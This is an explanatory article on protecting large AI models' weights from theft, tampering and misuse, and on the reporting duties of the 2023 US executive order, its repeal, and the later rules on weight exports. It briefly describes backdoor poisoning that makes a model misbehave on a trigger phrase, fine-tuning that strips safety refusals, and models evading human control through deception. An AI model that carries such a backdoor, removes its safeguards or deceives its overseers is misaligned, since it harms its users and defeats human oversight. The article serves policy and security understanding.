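# Securing large AI models against theft and misuse, and the security requirements of the 2023 US executive order on AI

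## Model weights, and what theft and misuse mean

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. The large models behind chatbots and coding agents are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers forward along connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs". A small language model has a few billion weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. The weights together encode nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

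President Joe Biden signed that order on October 30, 2023. It required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to tell the federal government, among other things, how they protected their weights and training runs. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required agencies to look for actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

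### How developers make a model and how people use it

During training, software sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far its output falls from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages. Pre-training comes first, using billions or trillions of examples and occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same weights in a shorter, cheaper round of training on selected examples. Developers use it to make a model good at a particular job and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Because those refusals are stored in the weights, a person who can alter the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

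Developing one model can produce several files worth stealing. Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training in case a run crashes. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, also counts these checkpoints and later fine-tuned versions as weights. A checkpoint from before safety training might be more useful to a thief than the finished model, since the thief wouldn't have to remove any trained refusals.

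Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. Most customers do this without access to the weights. Their software sends a request through an API (application programming interface) to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the output. A model that people can reach only through an API, app or website is closed. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, and a few release their training data and code as well as the weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that "open-weight" is the more accurate term for most public releases, because the developer usually withholds the data and training code and may attach a restrictive licence.

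Once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding its own copy against theft is pointless. Such protection matters for closed models and for models whose developers have not yet decided whether to publish the weights.

### How large the files are

The size of a model on disk follows from two numbers, the count of weights and the number of bits that store each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

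One trillion weights at 16 bits each take 2 terabytes. At 8 bits they take 1 terabyte. Storing the weights with fewer bits is called quantisation; it costs some precision, and in exchange the model runs on less powerful machines. For comparison, CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the sizes of Meta's LLaMA models of 2023 as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The formula gives these file sizes:

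| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Largest LLaMA | 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Real releases are roughly this size. The French company Mistral published an open-weight model in December 2023 as an 87-gigabyte download, as Willison noted at the time in *Mixtral of experts*.

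Two terabytes of weights fit on a pocket-sized drive, so their size does little to stop a thief who can plug a device into the machine. Sending that much data over a network is conspicuous. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, assumed that the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) would keep growing, and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. A thief can reduce this protection through quantisation. Converting 16-bit weights to 4 bits before sending them cuts the amount of data to a quarter, but makes the model somewhat worse.

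### Why the weights are the main target

Someone who copies a model's finished weights avoids the work and expense of producing them. A developer needs an enormous amount of computing, a large body of prepared data, and training methods that took years of research. RAND cites 2024 figures that put training costs at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

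The thief still needs hardware for inference and the model's architecture, but these are cheap compared with training. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At that price, the holder of a stolen GPT-4 could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before the running costs matched the $78 million training bill. The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect. RAND judges that a thief might work this out from the structure of the weights.

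A stolen copy also escapes the developer's control. The operator of a closed model can filter inputs and outputs, keep logs, suspend accounts, and fix a flaw for every user on the same day, but can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computers. The model's trained refusals would not last long either. Bengio and colleagues list several ways to strip them from open-weight models, such as fine-tuning on harmful examples or undoing the earlier safety training, and the same methods would work on stolen weights. Because closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, the thief would typically end up with a more capable model.

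Developers' other secrets are harder to keep than weights. An architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it, from researchers looking for improvements to engineers who make the model run faster. Much the same is true of source code and practical knowledge of what works in training. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a developer may never have had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky, and although many people and programs use them, few need to read the whole file, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers requests without handing over copies.

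RAND thus argues for concentrating on weights partly because they are valuable and partly because a defender can realistically protect them. The second reason doesn't show that the other secrets are worth less. Good training methods might be worth more to a rival with plenty of chips, because they would also help with its next model, while a stolen model becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. For someone without the chips or staff to train a frontier model, the weights are the only one of these secrets they could use immediately.

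Practitioners seem to agree that weights deserve special protection. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. A government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. Hardware that shields weights and other sensitive components while a model is running ranked fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for holding weights ranked eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers. This is a reason for some caution about its recommendations on testing and audits, but there is less reason for caution about those on hardware the company does not sell.

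### Four kinds of harm

People use "theft" and "misuse" loosely for several things. Four of them need to be distinguished, because a measure that stops one may have no effect on another.

Model weights can be stolen by an outsider who breaks in or an insider who copies the files. Someone outside the developer's control can then run the model indefinitely. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a competent spy leaves few traces and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet about it.

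A competitor can copy some, but not all, of a closed model's abilities without taking its weights. The competitor sends the model many questions through the API and trains its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Each request looks much like ordinary use.

In **misuse through an account**, the abuser gets the model to help with something harmful without taking the weights. They open an account, or hijack one with a stolen password or API key. Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the US Senate (2023), in a letter to Meta, noted that people had already used ChatGPT, a closed model, to create malware and phishing campaigns. But the developer can see the requests and cut the account off, so this kind of harm is the most reversible of the four.

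**Tampering** means changing the model instead of copying it. An attacker might add poisoned examples to the training data, or alter the code or the weights, so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. No unusual volume of data leaves the network. The developer then delivers the damaged model to its customers.

Limiting outgoing data makes model weights harder to steal but doesn't hinder a customer who asks for malware. That takes a measure such as an API filter, which doesn't protect the weights from theft. One harm can also lead to another. An intruder with enough access to copy the weights may also be able to change them, and stolen weights give an abuser a private copy, with no account that can be suspended.

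### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Two sets of weights did get out early on, both through people who had received a copy with the developer's consent.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that matched or beat much larger ones on standard tests. Meta offered the weights to researchers, whom it approved case by case. On March 3, a link to the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The download was a torrent, so everyone who downloaded the files also passed pieces of them to others, and there was no central server to shut down. Someone also filed a request on Meta's code page asking the company to add the link to its documentation. CyberScoop did not identify the uploader. A Meta spokesperson told the site that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

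Meta then tried to use copyright law to limit the model's spread. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated March 20, asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all the copies other users had made of it, 403 repositories in total. This made the files harder for casual users to find, but it could not remove the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

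Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that June. They called the outcome predictable and asked whether the company had considered giving researchers an API or a restricted environment on its own machines. Many kinds of research need only a model's outputs, so the question was fair. But the letter gave little evidence of actual damage. It described people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and showed that LLaMA would write a begging message in the name of someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had released LLaMA without safety fine-tuning, so an abuser had few safeguards to remove. By July Meta had published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

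The Mistral case grew out of that release. On or about January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that in most early tests by users, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said the files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2.

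A watermark can help show where a copy came from, but it does not stop anyone from using the copy or passing it on. Within days, another user had posted a version converted back out of the quantised format. Mensch did not ask for a takedown, and joked in a comment under the post that the uploader "might consider attribution". Mistral could treat the leak lightly because it regularly gave away models and already had newer ones.

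RAND counts the Meta and Mistral leaks as at least one case, and arguably two, of a leading model of its time leaking irreversibly. The leaks are consistent with the finding of no confirmed theft, because nobody had to break into either company. Each had placed complete copies of its model on computers it did not run, and after that the weights would stay secret only if everyone with access to a copy protected it.

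## What the October 2023 order required of developers

Most of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instructs federal agencies on matters ranging from visas for AI researchers to the labelling of synthetic images. Section 4.2 imposed duties on AI developers indirectly, by giving the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to require reports from companies. The department first did this with a mandatory survey.

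### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a)(i) applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. These companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis". Because the requirement also covered companies that only intended to build such a model, Commerce could ask about security before training began, while the developer could still easily change its arrangements.

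Clause (A) covered current and planned training. The developer had to describe the physical and cyber protections it had taken "to assure the integrity of that training process against sophisticated threats". Integrity here means that nobody has altered the data, code or weights without permission, so the clause mainly concerns tampering. The order doesn't define "sophisticated threats", so one company might take the phrase to mean criminal hackers and another a foreign intelligence service, and they would describe quite different defenses.

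Clause (B), which dealt with theft, required the developer to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what physical and cyber measures protected them. The owner and possessor are often different organisations, since a developer may store its weights on a cloud company's servers or lend a copy to a customer, as Mistral did before the leak of January 2024. A complete report would have named everyone outside the company who held a copy. The clause did not expressly require a developer to report a theft, but a cautious company might have done so because a stolen copy changes who possesses the weights.

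Clause (C) asked for the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system or try to make it misbehave in order to find its flaws. The tests were to follow guidance from NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of the Commerce Department. The developer also had to describe what it had done in response, such as steps to improve the results or to strengthen the model's security. Until NIST issued its guidance, the reports had to include the results of any tests the company had run on these topics:

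- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

A company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had no results to report under this interim rule. The clause was still the closest the order came to addressing misuse through an account, since the tests measure what an abuser could get from the model. None of the clauses mentioned distillation or required a developer to check who its API customers were.

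### Which models counted

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of weights, and can be used across a wide range of contexts. It generally learns by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data, without hand-labeled examples. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of these tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception.

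The last sentence of the definition includes models that have safeguards, so a developer could not avoid reporting by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by putting a filter in front of it. This is sensible where theft is the concern, since neither safeguard would stop someone with a stolen copy. The words about easy modification similarly cover a model that is harmless as released but would become dangerous after a little fine-tuning.

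The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training. The order therefore added a test that developers could apply in advance. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, and floating-point numbers are the kind computers use for fractions and very large values. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

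The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *The AI Executive Order* that the thresholds refer to "any model", while the required disclosures concern only dual-use foundation models. The firm thought the drafters had probably assumed that every model over a threshold would meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. That assumption is plausible for a general chatbot trained with 10^26 operations, but much less so for a network that only predicts protein structures, which has neither broad training data nor a wide range of uses. Commerce later planned a separate survey for the biological models.

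### How much computing 10^26 operations is

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about four more operations per weight. Commerce's proposed reporting rule of September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024) also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

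| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

The rule works well for GPT-3. Morrison Foerster cites OpenAI's figure of 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the general threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta published in 2024, would have needed about 2.6 times as much computing to reach that threshold.

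Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these the rule should count only the weights in use. If the hypothetical model in the table used a tenth of its trillion weights on each token, its training would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. The order's test therefore measured how much computing a developer had used, and only indirectly how big or capable the model was.

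Far smaller organisations could reach the biological threshold. A model with 10 billion weights crosses this threshold of 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and GPT-3 would have exceeded it threefold if it had been trained on protein sequences. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reported an outside estimate that one biological model was already over the limit. They doubted that the amount of computing was a good guide to danger in this field. Data quality matters more for specialised biological tools than for general models, and there is little research on how the tools' ability grows with computing.

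No developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler. A Biden administration official said the threshold was set to exclude existing models and cover the next generation, according to a press account cited by Morrison Foerster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate of two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025, three months after the order's repeal, and about 30 above 10^25. So while the order was in force, the general threshold mostly affected plans and unreleased models. The same paper's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. A fixed threshold would therefore have covered more and more companies, but the order told Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

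A developer could also try to stay just below the computing threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some to do this, as Nvidia had when it designed chips to fall just short of US export restrictions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around such a threshold, including distillation, fine-tuning an existing model, and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. Distillation makes the threshold look especially weak, because much of the computing behind the new model's abilities went into training the model it was distilled from.

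### Large computing clusters

Section 4.2(a)(ii) required companies, individuals and other organisations to report if they acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, and to give its location and total computing power. Under the interim conditions, this applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, whose machines were in a single data center and linked by a network of over 100 gigabits per second.

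To find how many chips this takes, divide 10^20 by the peak speed of one chip. Morrison Foerster quotes 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers, and at that speed about 50,500 chips make a covered cluster. But this rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because half of the weights in a fixed pattern are zero. Large training runs rarely use it. Without sparsity the H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second, and the number of chips doubles. The order did not specify which rating to use, though Commerce's proposed rule settled on the one without sparsity. Using Nvidia's 16-bit ratings on that basis:

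| Chip | Peak operations per second | Chips for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 321,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 44,000 |

The order did not specify a number format either. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which brings the number of chips back down to roughly 50,500.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another. At 40% utilization, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

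A smaller cluster of 20,000 H100s could do the same work in about 146 days at the same utilization. The developer would have had to report the model, but the owner of the chips would have had nothing to report under the cluster clause. An owner could also split a large cluster between two sites to keep each below the threshold.

Under the cluster clause, a company that only rented out machines had to report their location and computing power, but not the physical or cyber defenses protecting them. A developer that owned its data center had to describe those defenses under clauses (A) and (B). A developer that rented machines would have had to find out how the owner protected them to answer those clauses properly.

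### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

Most AI development takes place on rented chips, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, so the government can't tell from a list of clusters and their owners who is using them. To address this gap for foreign customers, Sections 4.2(c) and (d) directed Commerce to propose regulations for US providers of infrastructure as a service, meaning companies that rent out computing power, storage and networks over the internet. These duties were a step further from taking effect than the developers' reporting duties, because proposed regulations aren't binding until the agency makes them final.

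Under section 4.2(c), a US cloud provider would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used its machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. The provider would also have to cut off any foreign reseller of its cloud capacity that did not file similar reports about its own customers. For the time being, a model counted only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and on a cluster above the order's threshold. A foreign customer who exceeded 10^26 operations by training slowly on 20,000 H100s would not have triggered a report, because that cluster was below the threshold.

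Section 4.2(d) applied to foreign resellers' accounts regardless of what the customer wanted to do. Within 180 days, Commerce had to propose rules requiring US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verified the identity of foreign customers. Resellers would have to keep each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP address and time of each connection. Commerce could exempt a provider for a particular reseller, account or type of customer, for instance where good security practices already deterred abuse.

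These rules might have helped indirectly against theft. If a thief rented machines in the United States through a foreign reseller to run stolen weights, the identity records could have helped investigators trace the thief afterwards. The training reports would not have caught this, because the thief would be running a finished model rather than training one. The rules did not cover someone who used a model through its developer's API.

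### The guidance from NIST

The order came closest to describing good security in Section 4.1. That section gave NIST 270 days to produce, among other things, guidelines for red-teaming and a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, a catalogue of practices for writing software that is hard to attack. The companion was to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST released the companion on July 26, 2024, the last day allowed.

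The guidance takes the general framework and adds advice for AI developers, task by task. Each task has a priority, and the wording separates things an organisation should do from things it should merely consider. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, gave high priority to protecting weights from unauthorised access and modification. They recommend that developers:

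- permit only indirect access to weights, and give each person or program no more access than its work requires
- store weights separately from training data
- monitor the weights continuously for unauthorised changes and, if the model is closed, for unauthorised disclosure
- add further protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, or machines with no connection to outside networks

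The document suggests only that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights and confining all model development to environments the organisation has approved. It also recommends alerts when activity around a model passes a risk threshold, and lists theft of weights among the threats that developers should plan for.

This advice is reasonable, but an outsider could use little of it to judge whether a particular developer was secure enough. The developer decides how much monitoring to do, how many approvals to require and which attackers to withstand. Booth and colleagues write that the guidance is "not a checklist" and expect organisations to adapt it or leave parts out according to risk and cost. It was voluntary for organisations outside the government. It also excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, although a company serving a model to customers has to keep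 copies of the weights on the machines that run it.

The order did not connect this guidance to the reports on security. Clause (C) refers to NIST's guidance on red-teaming, but clauses (A) and (B) refer to no standard. A developer could therefore describe its protections in its own terms, without comparing them with NIST's recommendations.

### The legal powers behind the order

A president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or Congress grants the power to do so. Biden required the developers' reports and the cluster reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

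The relevant provision, in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". It covers reports, records, sworn testimony and the inspection of premises. Since 2003 it has expressly included studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, though the threat of prison might persuade its executives to comply. A neighbouring provision allows a court to order compliance.

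Commerce argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know whether those models were reliable and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. Morrison Foerster questioned whether the Act's definition of national defense was that broad. The Washington Times (2024) reported in March that a House committee was divided over whether the order was an illegal abuse of power.

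The government had the stronger argument where it asked for information, since the statute explicitly mentions industry studies. It is less clear whether a study can consist of continuing reports with no end date. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes this information power from the Act's core power to compel companies to accept government contracts or put them first. He calls Biden's use of the Act "far more modest" than compulsion would have been, though Republicans still criticized it sharply.

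Biden based the cloud rules on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. His letter to the Speaker of the House, sent the day he signed the order, cited the emergency over malicious cyber activity that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 (White House, 2023). This choice of law helps explain why sections 4.2(c) and (d) covered only foreign persons, and not Americans who rented the same machines for the same purpose.

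The order's legal authority may also explain why it required reports rather than a particular level of security. A power to obtain information is a weak basis for telling a company how to build its network. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI, counts the Defense Production Act among the most promising existing powers but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation.

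### Disclosure without a minimum level of security

Developers had to tell the government how they protected their weights and training runs, but the order did not require them to meet any particular security standard. A company that kept its weights on a badly guarded server could comply with clause (B) by describing the server accurately. Companies could be penalized for withholding information but not for weak protection, so even one with excellent security could break the law by refusing to answer.

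Reporting could still have made theft harder. To answer clause (B), a developer had to find every copy of its weights and everyone who held one, and some companies might not have had such a list. It also had to describe its protections in writing for a government reader. Heim and Koessler argue that this strongly pushes developers to take security measures, because none of them wants to look irresponsible to the regulator. The argument is plausible, especially for a company that hopes to sell to the government or expects stricter rules later. They offer no evidence that any developer improved its security for this reason.

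The government could also have acted on the developers' reports. Commerce wanted them partly to judge which models were secure enough to build into defense products, so a developer with poor protections could have lost military customers. Commerce also wrote that test results would help it decide whether to act "to prevent the theft or misuse" of these models by foreign adversaries or non-state actors. If officials had seen the same weakness at several companies, they could have warned those companies or asked Congress for a law.

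But any action after a developer filed its report was discretionary. Section 4.2 contained no standard by which Commerce could reject a developer's security as inadequate, and no procedure for ordering the developer to fix it. The section also did not allow Commerce to stop a training run or delay a release. Customers and investors could not use the reports to press developers for better security, because the law restricts publication of information that a company submits in confidence. This secrecy was reasonable, because detailed accounts of how each leading developer guards its weights would be very useful to a thief, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that a regulator's collected reports would themselves attract spies.

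The reports were also hard to check. The same paper argues that reporting could give a regulator real assurance only if the information were accurate and backed by other measures, such as external audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical method in existing regulation for confirming that a developer had reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. Security claims are even harder to verify from a written description, because a company's staff may ignore a strict access policy. The Defense Production Act would have allowed the government to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but section 4.2 did not direct Commerce to do either.

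## How the order was applied and repealed, and which rules followed

### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department gave the job of collecting developers' reports to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports and surveys industries that matter to defense. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The White House announced that month that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from these developers, "especially AI safety test results".

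Most of the companies' answers are secret because the act restricts their publication. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists what companies had reported by that October: the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. It does not mention how they protected their weights, although the order required that information too. Press releases cover only highlights, so companies may still have answered the security questions, but there is no public evidence of how well they answered or of officials asking any of them to improve.

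It is a little puzzling that companies sent test results. Heim and Koessler knew of no developer that had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, and BIS wrote in September that this threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The results may have been for smaller models, or for new ones that had not yet been released.

### The proposed rule for cloud providers

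Commerce also proposed its rule for cloud companies in January 2024. The proposal combined the training reports that Biden's order called for with identity checks on foreign customers. Trump had ordered Commerce to make cloud providers carry out those checks in Executive Order 13984, which he signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, so cloud companies never had to file the training reports. The repeal of Biden's order then removed the basis for those reports, but Trump's 2021 order stayed in place, so Commerce still had a basis for the identity checks.

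### The proposed quarterly reports

A one-time survey could not satisfy an order that called for information "on an ongoing basis". On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register. It would have worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run above 10^26 operations or the acquisition of a large cluster. The notices were due on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15.
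2. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the same subjects as the order, including the security of the weights.
3. If a notice or answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. BIS could send it back repeatedly until it was complete.
4. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time.
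5. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. After that it could stop writing until it had new activity.

Suppose a developer had planned to start a large training run on September 1, 2025. It would have had to report the run in its April 15 notice, which would have covered plans up to October 15. If BIS had sent questions on May 1, the answers would have been due on May 31. If BIS had then requested corrections on June 10 and asked a further question on July 1, the last answer would have been due on July 8. BIS would then have had a full description of the developer's security almost eight weeks before training began. But the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions and did not let BIS delay the run if the answers were poor.

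Under the quarterly calendar, a developer could also have started training before telling BIS. For example, one that decided on April 20 to start in June could have waited until July 15 to report it. This would probably have been rare, since companies arrange the chips and power for such runs many months ahead.

BIS kept the order's threshold for models but changed the one for clusters. The network linking the machines would have to exceed 300 gigabits per second, up from 100, which would exclude some clusters. The proposal also dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data center, so an owner who split a cluster between two buildings might still have had to report it if the connection between them was fast enough.

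The reporting duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign developer with no presence in the country would not have had to report. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of work for one person. This is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so the paperwork was a weak objection to the rule.

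A better objection was that BIS would have needed strong security of its own to protect the companies' reports from spies. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Under the proposal, companies would send their first notices by ordinary email, and BIS would tell them later how to submit their detailed answers.

Comments on BIS's proposed reporting rule closed on October 11, 2024. In *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, Egan, Simon and colleagues expected BIS to move quickly, although the proposal set no timetable. They also thought the reports might later inform export restrictions on the models. BIS restricted the export of model weights three months after comments closed, but it never finalized the reporting rule.

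### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The reporting duty depended on how broadly one reads "national defense". The act's definition covers homeland security, space, stockpiling, building and production for the military and the energy sector, and help for other countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure. It also takes in "any directly related activity", but it does not mention general-purpose chatbots.

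The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked large AI models to national defense because it expected military suppliers to build them into their products. It cited existing uses such as steering aircraft and missile launchers and picking out signals from noise.

This is a reasonable case for asking about security. If the military depends on a model, someone who can tamper with the model's training can damage the military. Tests of whether a model helps amateurs make biological weapons have a weaker connection to defense. BIS argued that the government had to prepare defense suppliers for enemies who might use AI to make such weapons. But by that reasoning the government could demand reports about almost any technology an enemy might find useful, which is roughly what Morrison Foerster and the order's critics in Congress had worried about.

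BIS justified requiring reports with no end date by describing them as an "ongoing assessment" that it needed because AI changes quickly. No court ruled on the breadth or duration of the reporting duty before the repeal.

### What ended with the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the revoking order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect reports from developers and owners of clusters, and the proposed rule on quarterly reporting no longer had an order to implement. The federal definition of a dual-use foundation model no longer triggered any reporting duty.

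The repeal did not change the Defense Production Act or NIST's advice on guarding weights, which had always been voluntary. Commerce could also still learn about some developers' models through agreements to test them before release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not make the results public and that not every frontier developer had one. These tests mainly measure what a model can do, so they are a poor substitute for asking a company who holds copies of its weights.

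### The export rule on model weights

A week before the repeal, the Biden administration issued a rule that dealt with weights more directly. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes it as revising the controls on advanced chips and adding a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule put these weights in their own export category, 4E091, and used the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations. A company would need a licence to send the weights to most countries, unless it had already published them.

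An export control restricts the legitimate holder, who can no longer freely place copies on a foreign customer's server or in an overseas data center, but it does nothing to stop a thief who is willing to break the law. The restriction might still have reduced theft by leaving fewer places to steal from. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with copies the developers had willingly shared. The rule also contained some security standards, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* mentions new requirements for storing advanced AI chips.

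The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advanced Compute Resources* gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with a few provisions. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the head of BIS had told enforcement staff not to apply it. The control on weights was therefore never enforced.

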